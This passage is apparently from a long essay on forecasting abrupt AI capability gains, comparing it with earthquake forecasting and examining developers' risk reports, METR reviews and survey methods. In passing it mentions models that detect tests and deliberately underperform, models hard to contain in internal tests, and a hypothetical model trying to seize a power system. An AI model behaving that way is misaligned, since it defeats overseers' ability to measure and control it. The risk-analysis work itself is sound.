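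A forecaster who saw reasoning models arrive in September 2024 therefore had grounds to expect faster progress, at least in mathematics and programming. But within a few months, developers had also given models more computing power for each answer and made heavier use of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Nobody can separate the effects of these changes using a single episode, so it is harder to say what to watch for next time.

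Jumps in technology may also cluster, as earthquakes do. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts studied 38 technological trends and reported that 15 had at least one sharp change of pace (*Discontinuous progress in history*, 2020). In 14 of those 15, a change of pace coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but if the link is real, a jump is a reason to expect more fast progress.

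Two AI cases give conflicting evidence on whether large capability gains cluster, as earthquakes do. The record score on Epoch AI's general index rose by 6.6 points in September 2024 and by another 6.0 that December, compared with an earlier pace of about 6 points a year. But according to an Anthropic statement that a reader quoted in reply to Forecasting AI Futures, Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend and its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was only 1.0 above it. Opus 4.7 is probably a smaller class of model, so the comparison is a weak test of clustering.

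### Looking for a base rate

The most systematic attempt to count jumps is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020. It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a trend had been rising by 2 units a year and then gained 200 units in five years, it had made 100 years' progress in five, which counted as a 95-year jump.

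The researchers found ten events that clearly put a trend more than a century ahead of its previous pace, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable, nuclear weapons and the intercontinental missile. Such jumps made up 1.4 percent of new data points and occurred about once per thousand years of a trend. Because the researchers had looked for trends likely to contain jumps, they treat these figures as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. They found no jump of even ten years in either of their AI examples, which were the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018 and AlexNet, a neural network that made important progress in image recognition in 2012.

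Applying these figures to modern AI gives very different estimates depending on whether jumps are counted per record or per year. By June 2026, 17 models released after GPT-4 (March 2023) had set new records on Epoch AI's index. At 1.4 percent per record, the chance of at least one huge jump in that period would be about 21 percent. At one jump per thousand years, it would be about 0.3 percent. The estimates differ because AI developers set records every few months, while the data points for older technologies were often years apart.

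The definition of a jump is also a problem. Even the survey's smaller jumps start at ten years, so Mythos Preview's seven-month lead in cyber skills would not have counted. A technology may also jump on one measure but not on another. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead in energy per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear progress in their cost-effectiveness.

Even for a single measure, the size of a surprise depends on the curve a forecaster expected. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship size had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if it had been accelerating towards infinity at a finite date. Researchers disagree about which curve AI progress follows. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-shaped curve and projects that progress will level off soon unless there are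 major breakthroughs. Epoch AI's data up to September 2026 show no levelling off, and the record score has still been rising by about 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived.

AI also has nothing like the Gutenberg-Richter law, which lets seismologists estimate the rate of large earthquakes from small ones. In 2020 Grace listed the distribution of step sizes as an open question, because a regular pattern would help to estimate the chance of rare large steps. The 17 records on Epoch AI's index cannot reliably be used to estimate the chance of a 12-point step. Two steps were larger than 6 points, and none of the others exceeded 3.2. Both large steps came with the first reasoning models, and most individual scores are uncertain by two or three points.

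Epoch AI publishes one forecast like those seismologists make. It gives a 90 percent range for the general score of the next model to set a record. For a model released on 3 December 2026, the range is 165.2 to 175.0, with a central estimate of 168.8. A model could be five months ahead of the trend and still fall within that range. Because the forecast is for a general score, it gives no probability for any particular dangerous ability.

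### An estimate from 24 releases

An invented example shows how much a forecaster can learn from a short record. Suppose a developer has released 24 models, and an independent panel has judged three of them to contain a surprising onset. The panel defined a surprising onset in advance as an abrupt onset to which its forecasters had given less than a 5 percent chance.

The simplest estimate is 3 in 24, or 12.5 percent per release. A common refinement, the Jeffreys prior, assumes very little about the rate beforehand and in effect adds half an event and half a non-event to the record. With $k$ events in $n$ releases, the rate $p$ then has the distribution

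$$p \sim \mathrm{Beta}\left(k+\tfrac{1}{2},\; n-k+\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

and its average is

$$\frac{k+\tfrac{1}{2}}{n+1} = \frac{3.5}{25} = 14\%$$

The 90 percent range for the chance that any one release brings a surprise is roughly 5 to 27 percent. The chance of at least one surprise in the next eight releases is 34 percent at the lower end of that range and 92 percent at the upper end.

This range accounts only for chance variation in a short record. It assumes that every release has the same chance of a surprise, that releases do not affect one another, and that the panel counted correctly. A stricter panel that accepted only two cases would have produced an estimate of 10 percent. If the panel overlooked two cases, the estimate should be 22 percent. The range also does not allow for a new training method that makes the next release unlike the previous 24, and the Parkfield forecast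 failed because of a similar omission.

Separating releases by method leaves even fewer from which to estimate each probability. Suppose that six of the 24 releases used a new method and contained two of the surprises, while the other 18 contained one. The same calculation gives 36 percent for the new method, with a range of 10 to 66, and 8 percent for the rest, with a range of 1 to 20. The new method has a probability gain of about 2.5 over the average release, but the two ranges overlap, so the difference could be chance. Halving the width of the original range would take about 96 releases, and developers would probably have changed their methods several times by then.

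The estimate is still a useful starting point. Someone who puts the chance of a surprise in the next release at 0.1 percent would have to explain why the three surprises in the past 24 releases no longer matter.

### The developer makes the hazard and holds the data

Unlike a seismologist, who cannot cause or postpone an earthquake, an AI developer chooses how long to train a model, what to train it on and when to release it, and earns money from the result. Publishing a low probability of a sudden capability gain makes a release look safer, while publishing a high one may advertise a powerful product, so outsiders cannot simply assume that developers' estimates are always too low or always too high and adjust for it.

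Risk estimates can differ widely within one organisation, as they did at NASA in the case of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. According to *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023), NASA's managers said they aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000 launches, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100.

Developers' control over training also makes their forecasts harder to test. If a developer forecasts a 30 percent chance of a dangerous onset and cancels the training run, nobody will learn whether 30 percent was right. A developer can partly avoid this problem by forecasting conditionally, such as "if training continues as planned until March". Testers would then score only the forecasts for runs that met the condition, which might be the runs the developer considered safest.

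Outsiders need the developer's data even to begin assessing risk. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that one of Anthropic's risk reports "relies substantially on non-public evidence", including internal tests and a staff survey. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that METR needed access to unreleased models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its own first report on frontier risks. Such access helps, but the public must then trust the evaluator instead of the developer. According to Globaia's summary of METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR thought the public had to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal.

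Public records have gaps as a result. Epoch AI's table of scores does not include Mythos Preview, although the size of that model's jump was one of the main disputes of 2026. When a developer announces a jump, it is reporting on its own product. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, for example, describes "a significant jump in cyber capabilities". Astra scored 100 percent on a test of turning known software flaws into attacks, compared with 78.5 percent for OpenAI's previous best model.

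### An onset can pass unnoticed

It was obvious that an earthquake had struck L'Aquila, but experts could not agree on whether Mythos Preview was an abrupt advance. According to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.28, depending on which earlier model marked the start of the faster period. *How good is Mythos?* argues that the model's widely reported success in the 32-step network attack did not imply a large jump, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already come very close.

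Other onsets may go unrecorded because testers can fail to draw out an ability. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a model might recognise a test and deliberately do badly. Any rate that a forecaster calculates therefore covers only the onsets that somebody noticed. Seismologists have a milder version of this problem, since they miss small shocks but can estimate the magnitude above which their catalogue is complete, whereas AI testers have no equivalent threshold.

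Changes in the overall pace of AI progress are also easy to miss at first. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) simulated a sudden doubling in that pace, and its method detected the change about three months late. Detection took about four times as long when the noise in the scores was raised from half to four times its assumed level.

The arrival of reasoning models fits this picture. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, within the 90 percent range that Epoch AI now calculates from the older trend. The first score above that range was 142.7, from OpenAI's o1 in December. Both comparisons rely on hindsight, because Epoch AI fitted the older trend to models released as late as February 2025. The date of the acceleration remained unsettled for longer. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, included a model from November 2025 and placed the acceleration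 in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models.

### Where AI is easier than earthquakes

AI researchers can repeat a small training run many times, as Howe did, and look inside the model as it learns. Seismologists cannot repeat the conditions in the Apennines to see whether the earthquake happens again, and they have to infer what is happening kilometres underground. A developer can also stop a training run, whereas authorities can move people away from a fault but cannot prevent it from slipping.

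A sudden gain in AI capability may not cause harm immediately. A developer that tests thoroughly may discover a dangerous ability before release, then add safeguards or withhold the model. But Barnett and Thiergart warn that thieves may steal an unreleased model, and that a model with aims of its own could do damage during training or internal use.

Some jumps are predictable because they depend on crossing a threshold. Grace's example is the intercontinental missile of 1957. A ballistic missile has to travel extremely fast to cross the Atlantic, so the first one to do so was bound to break the speed record by a wide margin. Someone who had been watching rocket speeds rise could have forecast the jump. Similarly, a tester who records how many steps of a network attack each model completes has some warning before the first full success.

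These advantages suggest that developers should borrow the form of an earthquake forecast but estimate the numbers in it differently. Repeated small training runs and detailed test results are likely to be more informative than a count of past surprises. Experts will have to use their judgement where this evidence falls short, and whoever publishes the figure should say how much of it comes from judgement.

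### Acting without a clear signal

Families in L'Aquila could take the same precaution against any strong earthquake, but no single precaution works for every sudden gain in AI ability. A power company might rehearse running its network by hand, while a supplier of laboratory chemicals might check its customers more carefully. Neither can do much with a 14 percent chance that the next model will surprise people in some unspecified way. Forecasts for particular abilities would be more useful, but there may be only one past onset on record for any given ability, or none. People would have more time to act than they do with earthquakes, since an AI forecast would usually cover months instead of days.

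People may fail to act even on a danger they can see. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, begins with a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time, but those with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10 percent of the time. Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, concludes that people hold back more from fear of looking foolish than from doubt that there is a fire. In his view, a fire alarm works because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

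He argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities, will have no such alarm. Even the people closest to a breakthrough can misjudge it. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. People can also dismiss each impressive AI result by saying that the task was easier than it looked. They are often partly right, because developers first succeed at the tasks whose difficulty people have most overestimated. The essay concludes, "You can either act despite that, or not act," a line quoted in the *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) of MIRI, the institute that published the essay.

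Yudkowsky also describes a conference panel whose members mostly agreed that such AI was far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two gave tentative answers. The panelists had been comfortable with a vague anti-alarm covering decades but hesitated when he asked for one that people could check.

His argument supports publishing probabilities when there is no alarm, but it casts doubt on whether those probabilities would change much. He expected people to remain about equally uncertain until very near the end. One reader compared this to rolling a 20-sided die until a 1 comes up. Before every roll, including the last, the expected wait is 20 rolls. A forecaster could correctly state a hazard of 5 percent per roll but would never have a reason to raise it. AI does not seem to be quite like the die, since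 researchers detected an acceleration in 2024, but a faster pace does not show how far there is still to go.

Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, replies that fire alarms are a poor model because people often ignore them, and few dangers have one anyway. Societies usually respond as evidence accumulates, discussion grows and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early. She accepts that people are too reluctant to show fear in public, but suggests that an alarm may help simply by giving cautious people objective evidence to point to, so that they need not defend their own judgement. A regularly published probability could serve the same purpose. Yudkowsky's worry remains, because this gradual process may be too slow, and Grace herself is not sure it is adequate.

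The philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. He applies this principle to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday and deal with the harms AI was already causing. The editors also argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. Price answers that regulators can address both kinds of risk, and that anyone who wants to set aside a possible catastrophe must meet a much higher standard of proof than someone who wants to examine it.

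This asymmetry applies only to decisions. As claims about what will happen, an alarm and an anti-alarm still need equal evidence, and the severity of an outcome doesn't make it more probable. Taken alone, the principle could also justify endless attention to any imaginable disaster, so applying it requires some evidence about probability.

Price suggests using commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. A developer could not demonstrate that level of safety from its record. After 24 releases without a catastrophe, the true rate could still be as high as 12 percent per release at the 95 percent confidence level. Showing that the rate is no higher than one in 10 million would take about 30 million releases without a catastrophe. The developer would instead need an argument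 about how the model works and what limits the damage it could do.

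## What AI developers and official bodies say about capabilities they cannot rule out

AI developers publish long documents about the dangers of their models but seldom state a probability. They mostly give ratings such as "low", or report that their tests could not rule something out. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the first of a regular series, rated four dangers. It rated the risk from automated research as "very low". It rated sabotage by Anthropic's own models and help with known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", and help with new weapons of these kinds as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

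The contrast in wording suggests that Anthropic considered the risk from automated research negligible, but it did not say so. One reader may take "very low" to mean one in fifty and another one in a million. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) quotes Anthropic's earlier explanation that "very low but not negligible" meant its models posed no "significant risk of autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes", which still left readers to guess what counted as significant.

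The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz doubts in *Anthropic Risk Report* that anyone has a strict definition of "very low", "low" and "medium". He also notes that Anthropic's next report, in August 2026, retroactively changed one of its February ratings from "very low" to "low". Without numbers, outsiders cannot tell whether the company revised its estimate of the danger or its use of the words.

### Sorting the statements

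The February report contains several kinds of statement about automated research, and a reader would need different information to check each one.

| What Anthropic wrote in February 2026 | Kind of statement | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The risk of a catastrophe is very low | Forecast in words | A number and a period |
| Claude Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, the point of fully automating research | Anti-alarm | The chance that this is wrong |
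| The company has no consensus on how likely the worst effects are | Admission of ignorance | The range of opinion inside the company |
| Progress has been fairly steady for about a year, with low confidence | Estimate of a trend | The figures and their margin of error |

The second statement, that a model lacks an ability, is about the present, but it implies a prediction that no user will manage to draw the ability out. The team that first tested GPT-4 Turbo on software flaws would have been wrong to predict this, because another team succeeded with better tools.

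The first and third statements are compatible because they concern different situations. The "very low" rating covers the models that Anthropic had in February, while the lack of consensus on likelihood concerns what would happen if AI could later do nearly everything that human researchers do. Someone who remembers only the rating may take it as reassurance about next year's models as well.

None of these statements is an alarm in the sense of a warning that a particular event will happen within a particular period, though people often use the word for any expression of concern. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* discusses another Anthropic report, about AI that could improve itself. It quotes the report as saying that if people could effectively slow this technology down, "we think that would likely be a good thing". This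 is a recommendation that specifies no event or period, so later events cannot show whether it was right.

### What "cannot rule out" leaves open

A developer that says "we cannot rule out that this model could help someone make a biological weapon" means that it doesn't have enough evidence to say the model can't. It could say this whether the probability was 1 percent or 90 percent. The phrase would set a lower limit on the probability if the developer also said how improbable something must be to count as ruled out. With a cut-off of 1 percent, for example, "we cannot rule it out" would mean "we think the chance is at least 1 percent".

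When no probability cut-off is given, people judge the phrase "cannot rule out" by its context. In L'Aquila, Boschi called a great earthquake improbable just before saying he could not absolutely exclude one, so the second remark sounded like a formality. A similar statement from a company about its own product sounds like a confession.

Readers also can't tell from the phrase "cannot rule out" why there is doubt. The model may have done well enough on a test to worry the testers, it may have reached the top of the test's scale so that its full ability can't be measured, or nobody may have run a suitable test. Only the first of these is evidence of danger, because in the other two cases the evidence is missing.

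In May 2025, Anthropic wrote that it was no longer comfortable ruling out that Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards, which are stricter than its basic set, ASL-2. The ASL-3 safeguards include software that screens conversations as they happen and stronger defences against theft of the model. Anthropic could rule out the need for them in a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4.

One of Anthropic's trials shows how a developer can end up unable to rule out a dangerous capability. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25 percent. Those who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63 percent, plus or minus 13 points, though all of them made critical mistakes. With Sonnet 4, the score was 42 percent, plus or minus 11. Anthropic had set its threshold for ASL-3 at 2.8 times the internet group's score, or 70 percent.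 Opus 4 scored below that, but its margin of error extended to 76 percent, while Sonnet 4's extended only to 53. In this trial, "cannot rule out" meant roughly that the threshold lay within the model's margin of error. Anthropic also considered other evidence, such as long conversations in which biosecurity experts tested the models.

Anthropic released Opus 4 with its stricter ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, without claiming that the model had the dangerous ability they guard against. That was sensible, because a precaution can be justified before anyone has proved the danger. But the label becomes less informative as a developer applies it more widely. By February 2026 Anthropic was using ASL-3 for Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, so people could not tell from the label whether the danger had grown from one model to the next.

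Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* mentions that in August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. "Critical" is the highest level on OpenAI's own scale. A delay can hurt a company more than an extra safeguard does, so the delay suggests that OpenAI took the possibility seriously. It doesn't indicate whether OpenAI put the chance at 5 percent or 50. OpenAI later released Astra, but the release alone doesn't show whether new tests had lowered the estimate or new safeguards had made the same estimate acceptable.

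Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold on its tests below the level of ability it considers dangerous, so that a model will trigger the alert while there is still time to prepare. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind said the model had not reached the dangerous level, but a revised version might within the next few months. Unlike the statements from Anthropic and OpenAI, this warning includes a rough period, but it includes no probability, so no outcome could prove it wrong.

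An alert threshold is a candidate precursor, like the signal Howe measured in small models, but a developer with only a handful of models cannot accurately measure the threshold's false-alarm and miss rates.

### Twenty attempts without a success

Developers can be tempted to treat a run of failed attempts as proof that a model is safe. Suppose that a model tries 20 times to seize control of the replica power system and fails every time. If $p$ is the chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of 20 failures in a row is $(1-p)^{20}$. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which such a run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

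$$(1-p)^{20} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.14$$

The test results are therefore consistent with a success rate of up to about 14 percent, or one attempt in seven. At a 14 percent success rate, an attacker who could try five times would have a 53 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

The true rate is probably below the 14 percent upper bound. The Jeffreys method used in the example of 24 releases gives an average of 2.4 percent here. Even at that rate, an attacker who could make 50 attempts would succeed at least once about 70 percent of the time.

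The bound falls slowly as the number of attempts grows. It is about 3 divided by the number of attempts, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

| Failed attempts, with no success | Highest success rate still compatible (95% bound) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even these bounds apply only to the model as the testers used it. If all 20 attempts failed because the model lacked one tool, an attacker who supplies it may succeed immediately. The attempts would also be weak evidence of what the model can do if it detected the test and deliberately failed.

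A developer can sometimes justify a lower figure for the chance of success by looking at how the attempts failed. Testers have much better grounds for confidence if a model fails 20 times without getting past the third of 32 steps than if it fails 20 times at the thirty-first. To call the chance negligible, a developer needs an argument of this kind as well as the number of failures.

### Sixteen members of staff

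Anthropic based its February rating of automated research mainly on a result that looked equally clear-cut. The rating concerns the danger that AI might take over so much of a developer's research that AI progress speeds up, which could bring forward every other dangerous ability.

Anthropic could no longer use its tests to rule out that Opus 4.6 was equivalent to an entry-level researcher. The model scored 0.613 on one set of research tasks, above the 0.6 limit up to which Anthropic could rule this out. It scored at or near the top of the scale on most of the tasks in another set. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff, and reported that none of them thought Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher with three months of work on its tools.

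METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, finished in April, found that the survey could not support the rating. The lowest available answer to the key question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the result would have been just as unanimous if all sixteen respondents had put the chance at 40 percent.

Five of the 16 had initially given a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. It said that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never answered the question directly, and METR objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted this as a no. METR had no reason to think that the company had pressed anyone hard, but it noted that people may give safer answers in a conversation than in a survey, especially when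 their employer follows up only on the worrying answers.

The survey's introduction also told staff that their answers would help decide whether the model needed a higher safety level, and a heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought both could have encouraged reassuring answers. Staff may also have overstated the model's abilities. *Wunan's Shortform* cites earlier METR research in which people overestimated how much AI helped them, and casts doubt on the large speed-ups Anthropic's staff had reported for a previous model.

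More broadly, METR objected that Anthropic had asked too narrow a question. AI could speed up progress enormously without fully automating research, if it wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people still chose the direction.

Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It had tested the model itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it was automating a dangerous field of research. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. So the rating may well have been correct, but people could not have known this from the reasons Anthropic gave.

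The most useful evidence in the survey was the staff's comments that Opus 4.6 could not manage itself through a week of ambiguous work and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities. These weaknesses are specific enough to check for in the next model. METR recommended that future surveys let people give any percentage, or at least offer an answer such as "less than 1 percent".

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

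By August 2026 Anthropic's policy also had a threshold for the pace of progress. The threshold is a doubling, meaning two years' progress in one, measured at the pace before AI contributed much to the research. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic regards the doubling as an early warning and mainly fears a period in which AI keeps speeding up its own development, with an effect like multiplying computing power by between a thousand and ten billion in a year.

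SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported on 14 August that Anthropic believed it had not met the threshold, but was less confident of this than before. The company explained that its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. This admission was helpful because it showed readers that the evidence for reassurance had weakened, though the conclusion was the same.

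In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. There it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also thought the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2".

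"Not yet" accurately described the central estimate, but it hid how close the decision was. If the uncertainty around 1.97 were symmetric, the chance that the true factor was above 2 would be slightly under half. Anthropic had some reason to think the chance was lower. But the public could not tell that the question was open, because an estimate of 1.1 would have led to the same announcement.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold by then. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that it had not, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). METR therefore criticised Anthropic for understating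 the acceleration in public, not for reaching a clearly wrong verdict.

### A threshold met by expectation

METR published a wider study on the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators spent 11 weeks on it, reviewing scores for unreleased models and data on computing power and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they said a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

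That wide range was justified. METR's main analysis of test scores gave a factor of 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, but the interval covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of the tasks was distributed, the factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the factor fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current increase to AI. The public cannot weigh all of METR's evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative.

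Anthropic changed its position within about two weeks, in a series of documents for its planned share sale. On 26 October it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The next day it announced that the company had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research.

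Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study and had not seen the redacted evidence. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) read the published findings as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. METR's estimates are consistent with either view. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one. That would still meet the threshold, because the policy requires only that automation account for a substantial part of a doubling, which 80 percent surely is. If the pace has risen by a factor of only 1.4, it has not doubled and the threshold has not been crossed.

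Anthropic had a good reason to include expectations in its policy. Its filing says that much of the evidence consists of lagging indicators. By the time test scores show a faster trend, staff have already done the research that caused it, so a company that waited for clear proof would strengthen its safeguards too late. Declaring the threshold met on a forecast gives the company more time to strengthen them. Anthropic could also have kept the August wording for longer, since the evidence from existing models was still ambiguous.

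The redactions are harder to judge. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers accelerate, and a safety document that helped competitors go faster would add to the danger it described. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

Anthropic could have disclosed more about what it expected without giving away its methods. Zinner notes that in the filing, the company does not say which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. The announcement is therefore closest to an alarm, but it has no date, so nobody can later show that it was false. METR saw forecasts for a future model, so Anthropic had more precise statements internally. A sentence such as "we think there is a 70 percent chance that our pace of progress will be more than double the baseline by 31 March 2027" would let people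 check the company's judgement and tell a competitor very little.

Anthropic had already published related estimates, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The company estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in a document about Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's study, and about 1.7 in another about a Haiku model. Readers could compare these figures with METR's 1.9 and ask why they differed. They could also compare forecasts with the estimates. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year, which was probably too low.

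### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to make similar judgements with less access to the models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls their position an "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, while evidence about its dangers accumulates slowly. Governments may adopt unnecessary or useless measures if they act early, but may leave people unprotected if they wait.

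Earthquake forecasters face the same two errors, a false alarm and a miss. Stating a probability would let officials compare these errors, though it would not remove the dilemma. "Plausible" could describe a danger with a chance of one in 100,000 or one in ten, but a measure that would be excessive against the first may be justified against the second.

Bengio and his co-authors mostly express uncertainty with words such as "plausible". They consider it plausible that AI progress will slow down by 2030, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. Almost anything that happens will fit one of these descriptions. A large panel may be unable to agree on how likely each outcome is, but it could publish the range of its members' estimates, as Jordan's commission recommended for rival earthquake models.

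The experts also use the phrase "could not rule out". They report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models after tests failed to rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This summary is fair, but a minister who reads it cannot tell whether the companies thought the danger was likely. In Anthropic's trial, the average score was below the threshold and only the margin of error crossed it. Another company may have had a stronger result, or no useful result at all.

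The *International AI Safety Report* originally appeared once a year, but Bengio and his colleagues added two shorter updates in October and November 2025 because the field was changing too quickly for an annual publication. Anthropic's August report described the situation on 15 July, a delay that Mowshowitz says would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. A rating that was accurate when experts wrote it can falsely reassure people who still rely on it after the danger has changed.

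### What employees think

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. According to the report, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and staff had found the stronger models hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the companies could fix the problem, while others wanted them to stop training. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, and that Anthropic might slow down or hold back.

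These views do not necessarily contradict the companies' published ratings. In August Anthropic rated the risk of misaligned behaviour by its models as "low", up from "very low" in February. That rating covered models that existed by mid-July, while the employees were talking about the strongest ones in November. But people outside the companies had no newer rating to compare with the employees' views and had to rely on a news report for signs that opinion inside had changed.

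The news report is also hard to weigh, because "many employees" could mean a majority or a few dozen people, and those who talk to journalists may be more worried than their colleagues. A company's own survey can err in the other direction, as METR found when it examined the February survey.

Companies could do better by surveying staff anonymously on the probability of a defined event and publishing the full range of answers. Anthropic has already said publicly that it has no consensus on how likely the worst effects of automated research are. It could also say whether its researchers' estimates range from 1 to 5 percent or from 1 to 60 percent. Without such a range, dissenting views may stay private, as Del Pinto's doubts did in L'Aquila.

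## When a small probability should trigger action

Suppose a developer publishes a probability, such as a 5 percent chance that its next model will be able to seize control of a power company's systems. It still has to decide whether to delay the model. The decision depends on how much a delay would cost and how much harm it would prevent, and people who study natural hazards have a simple rule for weighing these against the probability.

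### The cost-loss rule

Let $C$ be the cost of a precaution, $L$ the loss it would prevent if the event happened, and $p$ the probability of the event.

| | No event | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | $L$ |
| Take the precaution | $C$ | $C$ |

Someone who takes the precaution pays $C$ either way. Someone who does nothing loses $L$ with probability $p$, which comes to $pL$ on average. The precaution is therefore worth taking when

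$$pL > C, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{C}{L}$$

$C/L$ is the break-even probability. $L$ includes only losses that the precaution can prevent, so for evacuating a town, $L$ includes the deaths avoided but not the collapsed buildings.

The rule uses the current probability, not the probability gain. A thirtyfold rise changes the right decision only for precautions whose break-even probability lies between the old figure and the new one. Precautions with a lower break-even probability were already worth taking before the rise, and those with a higher one still aren't.

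### Would evacuating L'Aquila have been worth it?

Van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi (2010), in *When are mitigation actions warranted*, applied the rule to L'Aquila. They turned earthquake probabilities into expected deaths, and compared these with the cost of emptying buildings. Zechar, Wiemer and colleagues, in *Predictability experiments of earthquakes in Italy*, set out the calculation. It used the Reasenberg-Jones formula, population data and an inventory of buildings, and considered evacuating the two most vulnerable classes of building. The break-even probability was

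$$\frac{C}{L} = \frac{\text{people evacuated} \times \text{cost per person per day} \times \text{days}}{\text{deaths} \times \text{amount society will pay to avoid one death}}$$

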